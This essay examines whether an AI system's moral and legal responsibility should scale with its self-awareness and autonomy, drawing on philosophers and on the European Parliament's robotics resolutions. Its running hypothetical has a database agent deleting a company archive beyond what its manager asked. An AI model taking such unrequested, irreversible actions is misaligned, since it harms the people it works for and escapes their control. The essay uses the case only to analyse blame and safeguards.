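# Should an AI system's responsibility scale with its self-awareness and autonomy?

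## What responsibility, self-awareness and autonomy mean here

When an AI system causes harm that nobody intended, philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about who should answer for it. Some think a system should bear more responsibility the more it models itself and the more it does without human direction. Others reject this idea, or think that greater autonomy should add to the duties of the people behind the system. Part of the dispute is about words, because "responsibility", "self-awareness" and "autonomy" each have several meanings.

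Suppose a company gives a software agent permission to change and delete records in its database. A manager tells the agent to tidy the customer records. It merges duplicates, corrects addresses, and then deletes an archive nobody asked it to touch. Who is responsible for the loss?

### Kinds of responsibility

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility" using a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for everyone on board (role-responsibility). He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship (causal responsibility). Despite rumours that he was insane, doctors considered him responsible for his actions (capacity-responsibility). The courts found him legally responsible, and he is morally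 responsible for the deaths (the legal and moral varieties of liability-responsibility).

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapted the scheme to machines. They treat something as causally responsible for an outcome if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for it. By that test, the agent's delete command, the manager's instruction and the permission that let the agent reach the archive all caused the loss of the archive. The test does not rank these causes by importance. Many things can meet it, and even Hart's storms could.

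Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with an assigned task or position. Hart used the term broadly enough to cover two friends on a mountaineering trip, one looking after the food and the other the maps. In that sense, the database agent has a role too. Porter and colleagues are stricter and hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. They also say that assigning a role properly requires, among other things, stating it as clearly as possible. The manager's instruction to "tidy" leaves open whether an old archive counts as clutter.

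Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. In a common-law negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. A customer harmed by the deletion could try bringing such a claim against the company or the developer. Suing the agent would be pointless because, as Porter and colleagues point out, no legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons. Liability can also arise without moral fault, as under strict liability for defective products.

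Someone is morally responsible for an outcome when it is fitting to praise or blame her for it. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) separates this from mere causation with the example of a scientist carrying a tube of lethal toxin. If a fly in her eye makes her stumble and the tube breaks, she causes her colleagues' deaths but does not deserve blame for them, as she would if she had dropped the tube on purpose. Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility further. An outcome is *attributable* to someone when it came about through her voluntary agency, so that others can reasonably ask for her reasons. She is *accountable* for it when she also fell short of a moral duty or a standard of care, and so deserves resentment or sanction.

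Causation is necessary for liability and moral responsibility but not sufficient for either, so the fact that the agent deleted the archive is not enough to assign blame. Hart's remaining sense, capacity-responsibility, means being capable of understanding, reasoning and self-control. Porter and colleagues omit it from their scheme because they assume that people have it. Nobody can assume that about a machine, and a proposal to scale moral responsibility with self-awareness and autonomy is essentially a proposal about which capacities count and how much.

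### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, most theorists hold that moral responsibility requires at least two things: the right sort of control over one's actions, and knowledge of certain facts about them. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds a similar pair of conditions at the core of Hart's book and traces it back at least to Aristotle. Another entry in the encyclopedia, *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, illustrates the knowledge condition with a man who presses a button on a wall, starting a treadmill that a woman is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. Even if the man had perfect control over his finger, whether he deserves blame depends on what he was aware of when he pressed the button.

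Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, spell out both conditions with machines in mind. They understand control as responsiveness to reasons, meaning that the agent can detect considerations for and against what it is doing, including moral ones, and can act on them. This doesn't require conscious deliberation, since someone who jumps into the water to save a drowning child without thinking is still responding to a reason. It also doesn't require exemption from the laws of nature, so they see no barrier in principle to a machine having this kind of control.

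For knowledge, they list awareness of the action, whether it is right or wrong, its relevant consequences and the alternatives. For a wrongful act, awareness of one permissible alternative is enough. The agent need not consciously think about all this. An absent-minded driver who gets home safely uses information about where other cars are without attending to it.

In the archive case, the control condition depends on whether the agent would have acted differently if it had been given a reason to. Suppose the archive had included a note saying the company must keep it for an audit. If the agent would have read the note and left the archive alone, it was somewhat responsive to reasons. If no such note would have made any difference, it was not very responsive, however freely it moved around the database. The knowledge condition depends on whether the agent represented the deletion as a loss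 to the company and whether it represented asking first as an option. The same questions apply to the manager. She may not have known that the agent could reach the archive, but perhaps she should have checked.

### Senses of self-awareness and autonomy

In the weakest sense, a system is self-aware if it has a self-model, an internal representation of its own states, abilities, limits or situation. The database agent has a self-model if it keeps track of which tables it may write to and which operations it cannot undo.

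Agential self-awareness is awareness of oneself as the one performing an action. Farina (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, gives the example of Eva, who throws a cricket ball at a shop window without being aware that she is the one throwing it. If asked why she did it, she will deny that she did. Farina thinks a recording might establish some legal responsibility, but that it would not be reasonable to hold Eva morally responsible. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller include this kind of awareness in the knowledge condition and add that the agent must be aware of the action under an appropriate description. A man who knows only that he is contracting his index finger does not knowingly pull a trigger. Similarly, a software agent could record that it had issued a delete command without representing itself as destroying a company's archive.

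A system is phenomenally conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. Philosophers dispute whether agential self-awareness depends on phenomenal consciousness. Some use different distinctions. In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, for example, Rousse distinguishes the minimal self-involvement that comes with any experience from reflective self-consciousness, in which a subject commits to a view of how things are and revises it in response to reasons. Reflective self-consciousness seems to closely resemble one of the meanings of autonomy.

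Moral autonomy is the capacity to govern one's conduct by reasons or principles one accepts as one's own. Engineers usually mean operational autonomy, the range of actions a system selects and carries out without human direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) warns against confusing the two. It explains that "autonomy" in computer science tends to refer to performing complex tasks independently, for long periods and in unpredictable environments, while in moral philosophy it refers to acting on one's own authentic thoughts and motivations.

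Some philosophers object to the engineers' usage altogether because they think it conflates autonomy with automaticity. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports this objection and accepts part of it, but finds no absolute boundary between the two, since learning algorithms are at least more autonomous than coffee machines. The difference is still large for questions of responsibility. The company can double its agent's operational autonomy in a minute by changing a permission setting, but this changes nothing in the agent itself, and nobody would say that the agent had become a better judge of right and wrong.

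### The responsibility gap

Many proposals for giving machines a share of responsibility respond to a problem that Andreas Matthias named in 2004. *The responsibility gap* starts from the control condition. The manufacturer of an ordinary device specifies how it will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over both control and responsibility. If the device departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

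Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. Matthias first imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. A sandstorm obscures the view, signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. In his second case, the vehicle steers itself and stores images of the ground it has crossed to learn which terrain is easy. It again falls into a hole, but this time no command from the operator sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle acted partly on data it had collected after landing.

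Matthias's "responsibility gap" is the growing class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to take responsibility for. He describes control passing in stages from the designer to the machine and its surroundings. A programmer writes every line of a conventional program and can inspect it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly. A system that learns by trial and error while in service has to make mistakes to improve, so its designer must permit errors instead of removing them. Finally, an agent may act out of its creator's sight, where a fault can go unnoticed until it is too late to intervene.

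This picture may suggest that responsibility should shift by degrees along with control, but Matthias does not go that far. He attributes the erroneous behaviour to the machine, but concludes only that moral practice and legislation must find a way to deal with the gap, since giving up such machines is not realistic. He also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which hides an important difference, because an insurer can pay for a lost archive whether or not anybody deserves blame. The gap is hardest to close for blame, when a machine has caused harm and no person seems fairly blameable for it.

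His cases involve machines that learn while they operate, but the difficulty does not depend on such learning. Porter and colleagues observe that machine-learning systems reach goals without explicit instructions on how, and that language models with access to tools can now pursue complex goals independently over long periods. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* describes the gap as widening for that reason.

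But not every hard case is a gap. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in March 1987 and nearly 200 people died, investigators found open doors, a failure to check them, and faults in the ship's design. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the disaster to illustrate the "problem of many hands", in which several people are responsible but it is hard to work out how much each contributed. The chapter denies that autonomous systems necessarily create a gap. Even Matthias grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warning of its dangers.

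The deleted archive looks at first more like the ferry than the Mars vehicle. Someone gave the agent access to the archive, someone gave it a vague instruction, and someone may have released it without a confirmation step before deletions. People disagree about whether any blame remains once those who made these choices have answered for them.

### The general form of a scaling rule

A proposal to scale an agent's responsibility with its capacities has the general form

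R = f(S, A)

where R is the agent's responsibility, S its self-awareness and A its autonomy. This is shorthand for a family of claims. No equation of this kind has become established, and the literature offers scales in words and tiers of status more often than formulas. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), for instance, places a thermostat at no moral responsibility, a large language model at a partial degree, and a human being above both. It ranks them by autonomy and responsiveness to reasons. Self-awareness is not one of its two variables.

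Researchers have written equations for degrees of responsibility, but these do not include S or A. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, defines a degree of blameworthiness relative to an agent's beliefs, represented by a probability distribution over models of how the world works, and its values, represented by a utility function over outcomes. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) bases its degree on causal strength. In the simplest version, causal strength is how much an action raised the probability of the outcome compared with an alternative. Suppose the database agent put the chance of losing the archive at 95 per cent if it ran the command and 5 per cent if it asked the manager first. The difference is 0.9, which is a high degree of responsibility. A better self-model might still improve the agent's probability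 estimates.

Anyone who wants to turn R = f(S, A) into a usable rule has to settle four matters:

- Whose responsibility R measures. A value for the agent implies nothing about the manager, unless one also assumes that all the shares add up to a fixed total.
- Which kind of responsibility it is. A rule for allocating compensation has a different job from a rule for deciding how much blame is fitting, and causal responsibility needs no self-awareness at all.
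- How to measure S and A, and in which sense. If A is operational autonomy, an administrator who widens the agent's permissions thereby makes it more responsible.
- What shape f has. Suppose the agent scores 0.1 for self-awareness and 0.9 for autonomy, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The average is 0.5 and the product is 0.09, while a rule that requires at least 0.5 on both gives zero.

The main positions differ over the last choice, which alone can make the same machine half responsible, barely responsible or not responsible at all. Defenders of a rising scale hold that a machine's responsibility or legal standing should increase with its self-awareness or autonomy. On an inverted scale, greater autonomy or awareness gives the machine less legal standing and leaves more responsibility with people. Defenders of the threshold view hold that an entity without certain capacities bears no moral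 responsibility, so wider access to the database could never by itself make the agent blameworthy.

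## The case for responsibility that grows with the machine's capacities

Writers in ethics who argue that responsibility should grow with a machine's capacities often build on Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), which widened the class of moral agents to include software, organisations and animals. They define a moral agent as anything that can perform actions for good or evil, whether or not it has free will, emotions or mental states, and call the result "mind-less morality".

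### Agency without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders give three guidelines for what counts as an agent. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether it qualifies as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to describe it by.

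A manager who sees only requests and results would find the database agent interactive when it carries out her instruction, autonomous if it starts a nightly clean-up unprompted, and adaptable if it stops merging certain records after she has corrected it. An engineer who can see the scheduler and the stored corrections might find it only interactive, since at the engineer's level of abstraction a timer triggers the clean-up and a fixed program reads the corrections as data. A timer is therefore enough to make a system autonomous in this sense at the manager's level.

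They model morality as a threshold on the features the observer has chosen. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. They find this especially informative for software, where the features can be numbers. If the company sets the threshold at zero unapproved deletions, the agent crossed it when it destroyed the archive. That makes the agent "evil" in their technical sense but doesn't make it blameworthy.

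This paper's abstract separates morality from responsibility and concludes that a moral agent need not exhibit responsibility at all. It contains no scale of responsibility, though later authors sometimes credit the paper with one. On this view, machines can have accountability instead. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2024) quotes a passage in which Floridi and Sanders describe an outlook that relies on "moral agenthood, accountability, and censure" and need not rest on punishment and reward. Censuring a program could mean correcting it or taking it offline. Porter and colleagues describe a fuller kind of accountability, which involves resentment at someone who fell short of a duty.

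*Moral Agency in Silico* attributes a spectrum of moral responsibility to Floridi, but mainly based on a book he published in 2011. The 2004 abstract offers a wider notion of agency to those who argue that responsibility grows with a machine's capacities. People who built on that notion added the degrees of responsibility.

### Responsibility as a role in a system

In *Robots* (2012), Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü credited Floridi and Sanders with generalising the notion of an agent and proposed generalising responsibility in the same way, so that a machine could have "a certain degree" of it. They had a practical interest in the question because their group had built a robot that takes spoken commands and uses a camera above its gripper to monitor its work. They expected such robots to leave their fenced cells and work beside people, sometimes leading the team.

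They define artificial morality by analogy with artificial intelligence, as a machine's ability to do things that would require morality in a human. They conclude that it must come in degrees, depending on the machine's agency, autonomy and intelligence. A search program raises fairly simple moral concerns, whereas a highly intelligent and autonomous machine with a large impact needs more advanced ethical capabilities. A program that trades stocks or cars needs to follow the norms of that business and should not cheat its users to enrich someone else.

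This argument combines a design requirement with a claim about who is responsible. The design requirement is that the more a machine does unsupervised, the better it must be at taking moral considerations into account. Hardly anyone would object to that, but it doesn't follow that people should assign more responsibility to the machine. One could just as well infer that whoever builds a powerful machine bears more responsibility.

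Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü respond to what they call the classical approach to responsibility, which treats a responsible agent as a fitting target of praise or blame. It excludes machines because they lack mental states and because blame would mean nothing to them. They reply that people also infer one another's intentions from behaviour, and can inspect a computer's workings more easily than a human mind. This reply is weaker than it looks, because being able to inspect a machine's workings does not show that it has intentions. Their second reply matters more to whether responsibility should grow with a machine's capacities. They argue that the classical objections treat the machine as an isolated individual, when it is part of a network of designers, manufacturers, maintenance staff and users.

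Within such a network, they favour a pragmatic approach that they trace to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and P. F. Strawson. On this view, moral responsibility is a social mechanism for encouraging good actions and reducing bad ones, and it makes sense for any agent that can perform a task and assess the outcome. In a footnote, they explain that for robots they mean responsibility as a domain of tasks, the things one is supposed to do. This is role responsibility, although they often call it moral responsibility.

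Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü take as their model the High Reliability Organisation, a kind of organisation in aviation, healthcare and the nuclear industry that does complex and risky work safely. These organisations assign tasks to each member and treat errors mainly as a chance to learn. When something goes wrong, staff ask what failed before they ask who failed. Applying this approach to machines, the two argue that if engineers can make a system safe by reprogramming the agent, that solves the problem, and that designers who try to build a punishable machine have misunderstood what punishment is for.

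The idea of degrees of responsibility comes from organisational hierarchies, where leaders have more responsibility, and more complex responsibility, than people at the bottom, though everyone's contribution is necessary. A machine could start near the bottom and take on more responsibility as its competence grows. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü say that artificial responsibility can "by no means" reduce the responsibility of the engineers, and they put the burden of proving that an intelligent machine is harmless on its manufacturer.

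Twelve years later, Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues stated the scale more directly, describing responsibility as a spectrum rather than a yes-or-no variable. In their account, people design, oversee and update a system's ethical features, and the AI is responsible for carrying out its tasks ethically. They illustrate this with a proposal by Basti and Vitiello, who would treat even an opaque system as ethically accountable if its training included ethical constraints and it could assess a decision ethically before acting on it. A trading system, for example, would maximise profit subject to constraints on where the invested capital comes from and where it goes. Since machines act faster than anyone can supervise, Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues also suggest having other AI systems monitor them and alert human operators.

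They add that responsibility delegated to AI "cannot focus on blame", and that ultimate responsibility stays with people. So their spectrum measures the size of a role, but they do not specify how large a role a given level of autonomy or intelligence warrants. A company would have to decide that for itself. In a doctoral thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, Porter draws a different lesson from delegation, arguing that responsibility in the sense of attributability traces back to the people who decided to delegate.

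### Dividing responsibility between people and machines

Strasser (2021), in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, goes further and asks whether a machine might sometimes deserve a larger share of moral responsibility than the person working with it. She assumes that moral agency comes in degrees and that some machines can have a minimal form of it without consciousness, and then asks how to divide responsibility.

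She distinguishes two kinds of criteria. Interaction-related criteria concern each party's ability to anticipate the other's behaviour, foresee consequences, choose among actions, and intervene. A party with better developed abilities bears a larger share of responsibility. Socially constructed criteria come from standing relationships, such as those between parents and children or superiors and employees, and determine part of the distribution before anyone acts.

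For adults and children, abilities and social relationships usually assign responsibility to the same person. Adults foresee more and can intervene more often, and parents are responsible for their children anyway. Strasser thinks the two criteria give different answers for machines. A machine may process more data in less time than its human partner, who may be unable to predict what it will do or react quickly enough to stop it. In terms of abilities, the machine then looks more like the adult and the person more like the child, but under existing social relationships only people can be responsible, because society treats every machine as a tool.

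In Strasser's example of a driving lesson, the instructor bears more responsibility than the learner because she can handle situations the learner cannot. Strasser then replaces the instructor with a driving assistance system that intervenes in the same situations. She admits this is rather fictional, but suspects that assessing responsibility by abilities would give much the same result. Under the existing relationships, however, we could only blame people or speak of a responsibility gap. She sees such conflicts as a reason to reconsider those relationships.

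The comparison between the machine and the adult has a problem. Speed and memory increase a machine's influence over the outcome, but influence is only part of the control condition, which on Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's account also requires responding to moral reasons. Children become more responsible partly because they come to understand why some of the outcomes they can predict would be wrong. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any adult, but nobody holds it partly responsible for a tax return. Strasser leaves open whether a machine's failure to meet the conditions of full moral agency should reduce its share of responsibility in general.

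Strasser's account also doesn't make the machine's share of responsibility rise steadily with its operational autonomy. If a person has complete control, the machine is a tool and bears only causal responsibility. If both can intervene, they may share moral responsibility. But if the person can do nothing after starting the machine, Strasser no longer counts the case as a social interaction, because the person contributes so little to the action. Her criteria for dividing responsibility therefore apply to a middle range of autonomy and give little guidance on the most autonomous machines.

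### Status, duties and self-evaluation

None of these proposals relies much on self-awareness, but Ashrafian (2014) does. In *Artificial Intelligence and Robot Responsibilities*, he considers future machines that are self-conscious, rational and sentient, and argues that if they are to have rights, they must have matching duties.

Ashrafian begins with an imaginary war. Robots are about to capture land, which would probably end the fighting, when children from the other side attack them. The robots refuse to fight back, and some of the children are badly injured in the attack. The robots stop to treat them and lose the land, so the war goes on. Ashrafian asks whether the robots should have treated the children even though a longer war might cost many more lives. The question makes sense only if the robots had a duty of their own to weigh against their orders.

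He draws the content of such duties from two declarations of human responsibilities from the late 1990s and adds a rule that human needs come first. His revision of one article gives every individual, of whatever "technological origin", a primary responsibility to treat people humanely and a secondary one to treat artificial individuals humanely where the two do not conflict.

Ashrafian bases his proposal for machines' legal status on Roman law, which ranked free people in tiers. *Peregrini*, free inhabitants of the provinces, could serve as auxiliary soldiers but had few other rights. Holders of Latin rights could do business and marry, and Roman citizens had full rights. Ashrafian would start advanced machines as *peregrini* or with partial Latin rights. The law would protect them and they could work in healthcare or defence, but they could not replicate themselves, hold public office,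 or own land or a business. Eventually they might gain full personhood, with greater responsibilities and rights, much as the emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to freeborn men across the empire in 212 AD.

The Roman precedent shows that a society can operate several grades of legal status at once, but it is poor evidence that the grades should follow capacities, because provincials did not gain citizenship by becoming more rational or self-aware. Ashrafian himself says that non-Romans had aptitudes comparable to those of Romans, and that Caracalla's likely motive for extending citizenship was to increase the number of taxpayers.

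Ashrafian's tiers also have a threshold. He reserves moral and legal responsibility for machines with the right psychological qualities, and he rejects a close comparison with animals because it would be nonsensical to praise or blame them. On this view, a machine qualifies for responsibility by being sentient and rational, and becoming more self-aware after that need not move it to a higher tier.

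*Moral Agency in Silico* comes closer to a continuous rule. It extends the theory by adding self-evaluation to autonomy and responsiveness to reasons. A system with self-referential processing can represent its earlier decisions and outputs, and one with self-evaluation also judges them against its goals or principles and corrects itself. The paper hypothesizes that a system's degree of moral agency varies with its capacity for self-evaluation and doesn't require consciousness.

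Its author, Morgan Porter, tested four language models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, set to make their outputs as repeatable as possible. Each model had to choose whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its one passenger or two pedestrians, and give each outcome a value from −100 to +100. Porter then made the passenger the model's "mother" and raised the number of pedestrians to find how many it would take to change the model's choice. Next, Porter introduced imaginary friends who expressed disapproval. Finally, Porter asked the model to review its decisions for inconsistencies and revise its moral framework if it chose to.

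Porter reports that the models adjusted their choices in response to new information and to inconsistencies they had found, and takes this as evidence of moral agency in degrees. It is some evidence that the models respond to reasons, since a system that gave the same answer whatever the facts would not have adjusted its choices. But a prompt that asks for inconsistencies can lead a model to produce some even if it would not have checked its decisions unprompted. The experiment also tested the models' answers about an imaginary car, which may differ from how they act with real permissions. The numbers it produced are values of outcomes and tipping points, and turning them into degrees of responsibility would take a further argument.

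### The arguments for degrees

The most familiar argument for a rising scale is that human responsibility already varies. Strasser notes that people hold children less responsible than adults, and hold anyone less responsible when their abilities are impaired or not yet fully developed. Difficulty also seems to matter. If one clerk deletes the archive on a quiet morning and another does so at the end of a double shift with three alarms going off, most people would blame the second less, even if both knew the rules. People also differ in how responsive they are to reasons. A clerk who would have stopped on seeing a note that the archive was needed for an audit is more responsive than one who would have stopped only if a director had shouted at her.

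If the capacities behind human responsibility come in degrees, it seems odd to say that a machine with some of them has no responsibility at all. But human responsibility also has cut-offs. Strasser cites a provision of German criminal law that treats people as incapable of culpability, rather than less culpable, if a serious mental disorder prevents them from recognising that an act is wrong or from acting on that recognition. Defenders of the threshold view add that an agent must already be capable of responsibility to be partially responsible.

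A related argument is that any sharp line would be arbitrary. If the database agent went through a hundred versions, each slightly better than the last at recognising how a deletion would harm the company, it would be strange for version 61 to bear no responsibility and version 62 to bear all of it. Several philosophers have proposed intermediate levels. Wallach and Allen, whom Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü quote, place "functional morality" between merely operational morality and genuine moral agency, and Asaro proposes a continuum from completely amoral to fully moral agents.

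This is a good argument against a sudden jump from no responsibility to full responsibility, but it does not show that even the least capable systems have some. Nobody can name the day a child becomes responsible for what she does, yet a newborn bears no blame. Responsibility may likewise stay at zero across a wide range of machine capacities before it gradually increases, and today's systems might fall within that range.

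The argument from safety concerns the effects of treating machines as having responsibilities. If everyone knows what a machine is supposed to check, when it should stop and whom it should alert, mistakes should be easier to prevent and trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this prospective responsibility, meaning what someone ought to do from now on, which is separate from establishing fault afterwards.

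I think this is the best argument for a scale of roles, though it rests on analogy. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü describe how safe organisations work but do not compare accident rates with and without assigning responsibilities to machines. Part of the analogy also fails, because a hospital avoids blaming staff partly so that they will report their mistakes, whereas engineers can make a program log every deletion without such a policy. The careful allocation of tasks does carry over, but an ordinary specification can set that out without mentioning morality. The argument therefore supports giving machines well-defined roles more strongly than it supports calling those roles moral.

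A final argument concerns the responsibility gap, which arises when people are less responsible for what a machine did because they could not foresee or control it. Strasser suggests that the machine might then take a larger share of the responsibility and so help to fill the gap. The main problem, as she recognizes, is that machines cannot suffer from punishment, so it is unclear what would follow from holding one responsible. She provisionally proposes liability insurance for artificial agents, which would at least cover the financial damage.

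Insurance does not settle who is to blame, and a scale of responsibility that rises with a machine's abilities has trouble settling it too. Role responsibility can plausibly grow with those abilities, but giving the machine a bigger role does not give us anyone to blame. The machine itself could fill that gap if it could be blameworthy, but the writers who make the best case for degrees of responsibility explicitly set blame aside. Whether the machine's share of responsibility reduces that of the people involved is a separate question.

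### Which kinds of responsibility can rise

*Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard 2021) focuses on how people hold one another responsible rather than broadening the notion of agency to include machines. Drawing on Gary Watson and David Shoemaker, Tigard divides what Porter and colleagues call attributability into attributability and answerability. An action is attributable to an agent if it reflects something about that agent, and the agent is answerable if others can demand its reasons for acting. Accountability, which involves blame and sanctions, remains separate from both.

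Attributability could rise by degrees. If the database agent deletes old archives in a hundred different tests, the deletions reflect a stable tendency, whereas a single deletion after a corrupted instruction reveals little about the agent. A critic can still insist that real attributability requires voluntary agency, in which case the tests show only how reliably the program behaves.

An agent's answerability could also increase, at least in a functional sense. An agent that can explain that it deleted the archive after mistaking it for a duplicate is more answerable than one that can produce only a log of commands, provided the explanation reports what actually led to the deletion and wasn't invented afterwards. A self-model might help, because an agent that represents its own limits could also report that it had been unsure whether the archive was still needed.

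Accountability is the hardest kind of responsibility to scale. Tigard looks for general ways to hold diverse things responsible, and concedes that these will differ from the robust kinds of responsibility people ascribe to natural moral agents. He notes that we fine corporations even though a corporation is unlikely to respond as a guilty person should. On this approach, whether a machine can be accountable depends partly on whether imposing sanctions for its errors has the desired effect.

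Tigard observes that such sanctions are less likely to succeed against an AI system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence. If accountability depends on sanctions working, it could rise with a machine's capacities for a while and then fall, which is awkward for the view that it should keep rising. Someone who bases accountability on what a machine deserves can avoid this result, but has to explain why a machine deserves anything.

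### A small share of responsibility for the archive

Suppose the company gives its database agent a modest functional responsibility for the records it handles. The company can start by replacing the instruction to "tidy" with a defined role. The agent may merge duplicates and correct addresses. Before deleting anything, it must look for a retention note and estimate what the company would lose, and it must ask the manager if it cannot undo the deletion. Engineers would train and test the agent on these rules, roughly as Basti and Vitiello's conditions require, and a separate program could watch for unusual deletions.

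The company can then expand the agent's role. At first, it might let the agent delete up to 50 records at a time, all recoverable for thirty days. If the agent went three months without an unapproved deletion and asked for help in the right cases, the company might raise the limit to 500. The agent's responsibility would grow with its demonstrated competence, including its ability to recognise when a task was beyond its abilities. By Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü's standards, an administrator who raised the limit without such evidence would have failed in her own duty to ensure that the agent behaves acceptably.

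Suppose the agent now deletes an archive anyway. Under this kind of scheme, the staff restore what they can, find out whether the agent missed the note or misjudged it, and lower its limit until it passes the relevant tests. They also ask why the backup failed and whether the manager had ignored earlier warnings. None of this requires anyone to resent the agent. Its share of the responsibility consists of the checks it must make and the permissions it can lose. It can't compensate a customer, because it has no money, and if the company insures it, as Strasser suggests, the company will pay the premiums.

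## Legal scales that shift responsibility towards machines or towards people

Lawmakers have to decide who pays when a machine causes damage, even if no one deserves blame. The machine's autonomy might be a reason to make its maker and owner less liable, because they did not choose what it did, or more liable, because they released something they could not fully control. The European Parliament moved from the first approach to the second in less than nine months.

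### The European Parliament's change of direction

Mady Delvaux drafted the Parliament's resolution on robots, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), for its legal affairs committee. In it, she called a robot's autonomy purely technological, so she meant operational autonomy.

Under her draft, the liability of the people ultimately responsible would be proportionate to the instructions they gave the robot and to its autonomy. The more autonomous the robot was, or the better it could learn, the less responsibility other parties should bear. But the longer a robot's "education" had lasted, the more responsibility its "teacher" should bear.

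Delvaux gave no formula, but a simple one shows the effect. If autonomy is scored from 0 to 1, people's share of liability could be one minus the machine's score. If the database agent scores 0.2, the people behind it owe 80 per cent of the customers' losses. If an administrator widens its permissions and the score rises to 0.9, they owe 10 per cent. A long period of training might shift some liability back to the trainer, but the draft has no rule for weighing one scale against the other.

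The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), adopted on 16 February, dropped the clause that lowered other parties' responsibility. Under the adopted text, greater autonomy, greater learning capability and longer training all increase the trainer's responsibility. Parliament added that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. The committee had changed the wording before the full Parliament voted, since Delvaux (2017) presented the new version on 27 January in *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*.

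Parliament made other edits in the same direction. Delvaux had argued that autonomous robots are less and less like simple tools, and that the law therefore needed rules on how to hold a machine "partly or entirely" responsible. Parliament kept the remark about tools but asked for clarity about the liability of "various actors". Delvaux had also written that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics apply to designers, producers and operators until robots become self-aware, if they ever do. Parliament removed the condition about self-awareness and applied the laws to the same people even when their robots have built-in autonomy and can teach themselves.

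Liability doesn't require moral fault, and a trainer can often reduce the risk before anything goes wrong. Both points support the adopted rule, though it may seem unfair to trainers, who have less control over a machine the more it learns by itself. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a "risk management approach", which places liability on whoever can minimise a risk and deal with its effects, instead of on whoever was negligent. It named strict liability as the alternative. Delvaux's first draft had preferred strict liability, which requires the victim to prove only the damage and its causal link to the robot's harmful functioning.

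The adopted paragraph is still hard to apply. Parliament warned against confusing skills a robot acquires through training with skills that depend strictly on its own learning. Suppose the database agent learned while in service that old archives are usually clutter. Its ability to learn makes the trainer more responsible, but the harmful habit did not come from her training. Parliament did not settle which consideration should take priority. The paragraph also did not bind any court, because Parliament was only asking the Commission to propose legislation.

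### Electronic persons

Parliament also asked the Commission to explore whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons". In Delvaux's first draft, an electronic person would have specific rights and obligations, including an obligation to make good any damage it caused. Parliament kept that obligation, dropped the mention of rights, and postponed the idea to "the long run".

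The proposal was on a list of ways to compensate victims. Producers or owners might have to insure their robots, as car owners do, and a compensation fund could cover uninsured damage. Each robot would have a registration number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the contributors and the limits on what the fund would pay. Parliament left out Delvaux's suggestion that the fund could also receive investments, donations and payments for the robot's work, which would have given an electronic person money to pay damages.

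The legal affairs committee had meanwhile commissioned a study from the lawyer Nathalie Nevejans, who rejected electronic personhood outright. *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016) argued that a company can act in law only because people act for it. She reasoned that if a human also acts for the robot, the electronic person is an elaborate fiction with no purpose. If nobody does, the law would be treating a machine without consciousness, feelings or a will of its own as an independent legal actor, which she considered impossible.

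The first half of this dilemma is hasty. Companies also have people behind them, but incorporation is still useful because it separates the company's money and debts from those of its shareholders. An electronic person with its own fund could provide a similar separation. This might not benefit victims, however, since it would also protect the people behind the robot.

Nevejans also feared that giving robots duties would mean giving them rights, so that a farm robot might demand leave or a robot in a dangerous place might refuse to continue. This would follow only if legal personality had to include every right and duty, and it doesn't have to. It is harder to answer her practical objection that, if the aim is to compensate victims, insurance and a compensation fund can do so without making the machine a legal person. She wanted lawmakers to avoid even the phrase "robots' liability", because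 it suggests that the robot itself might be liable.

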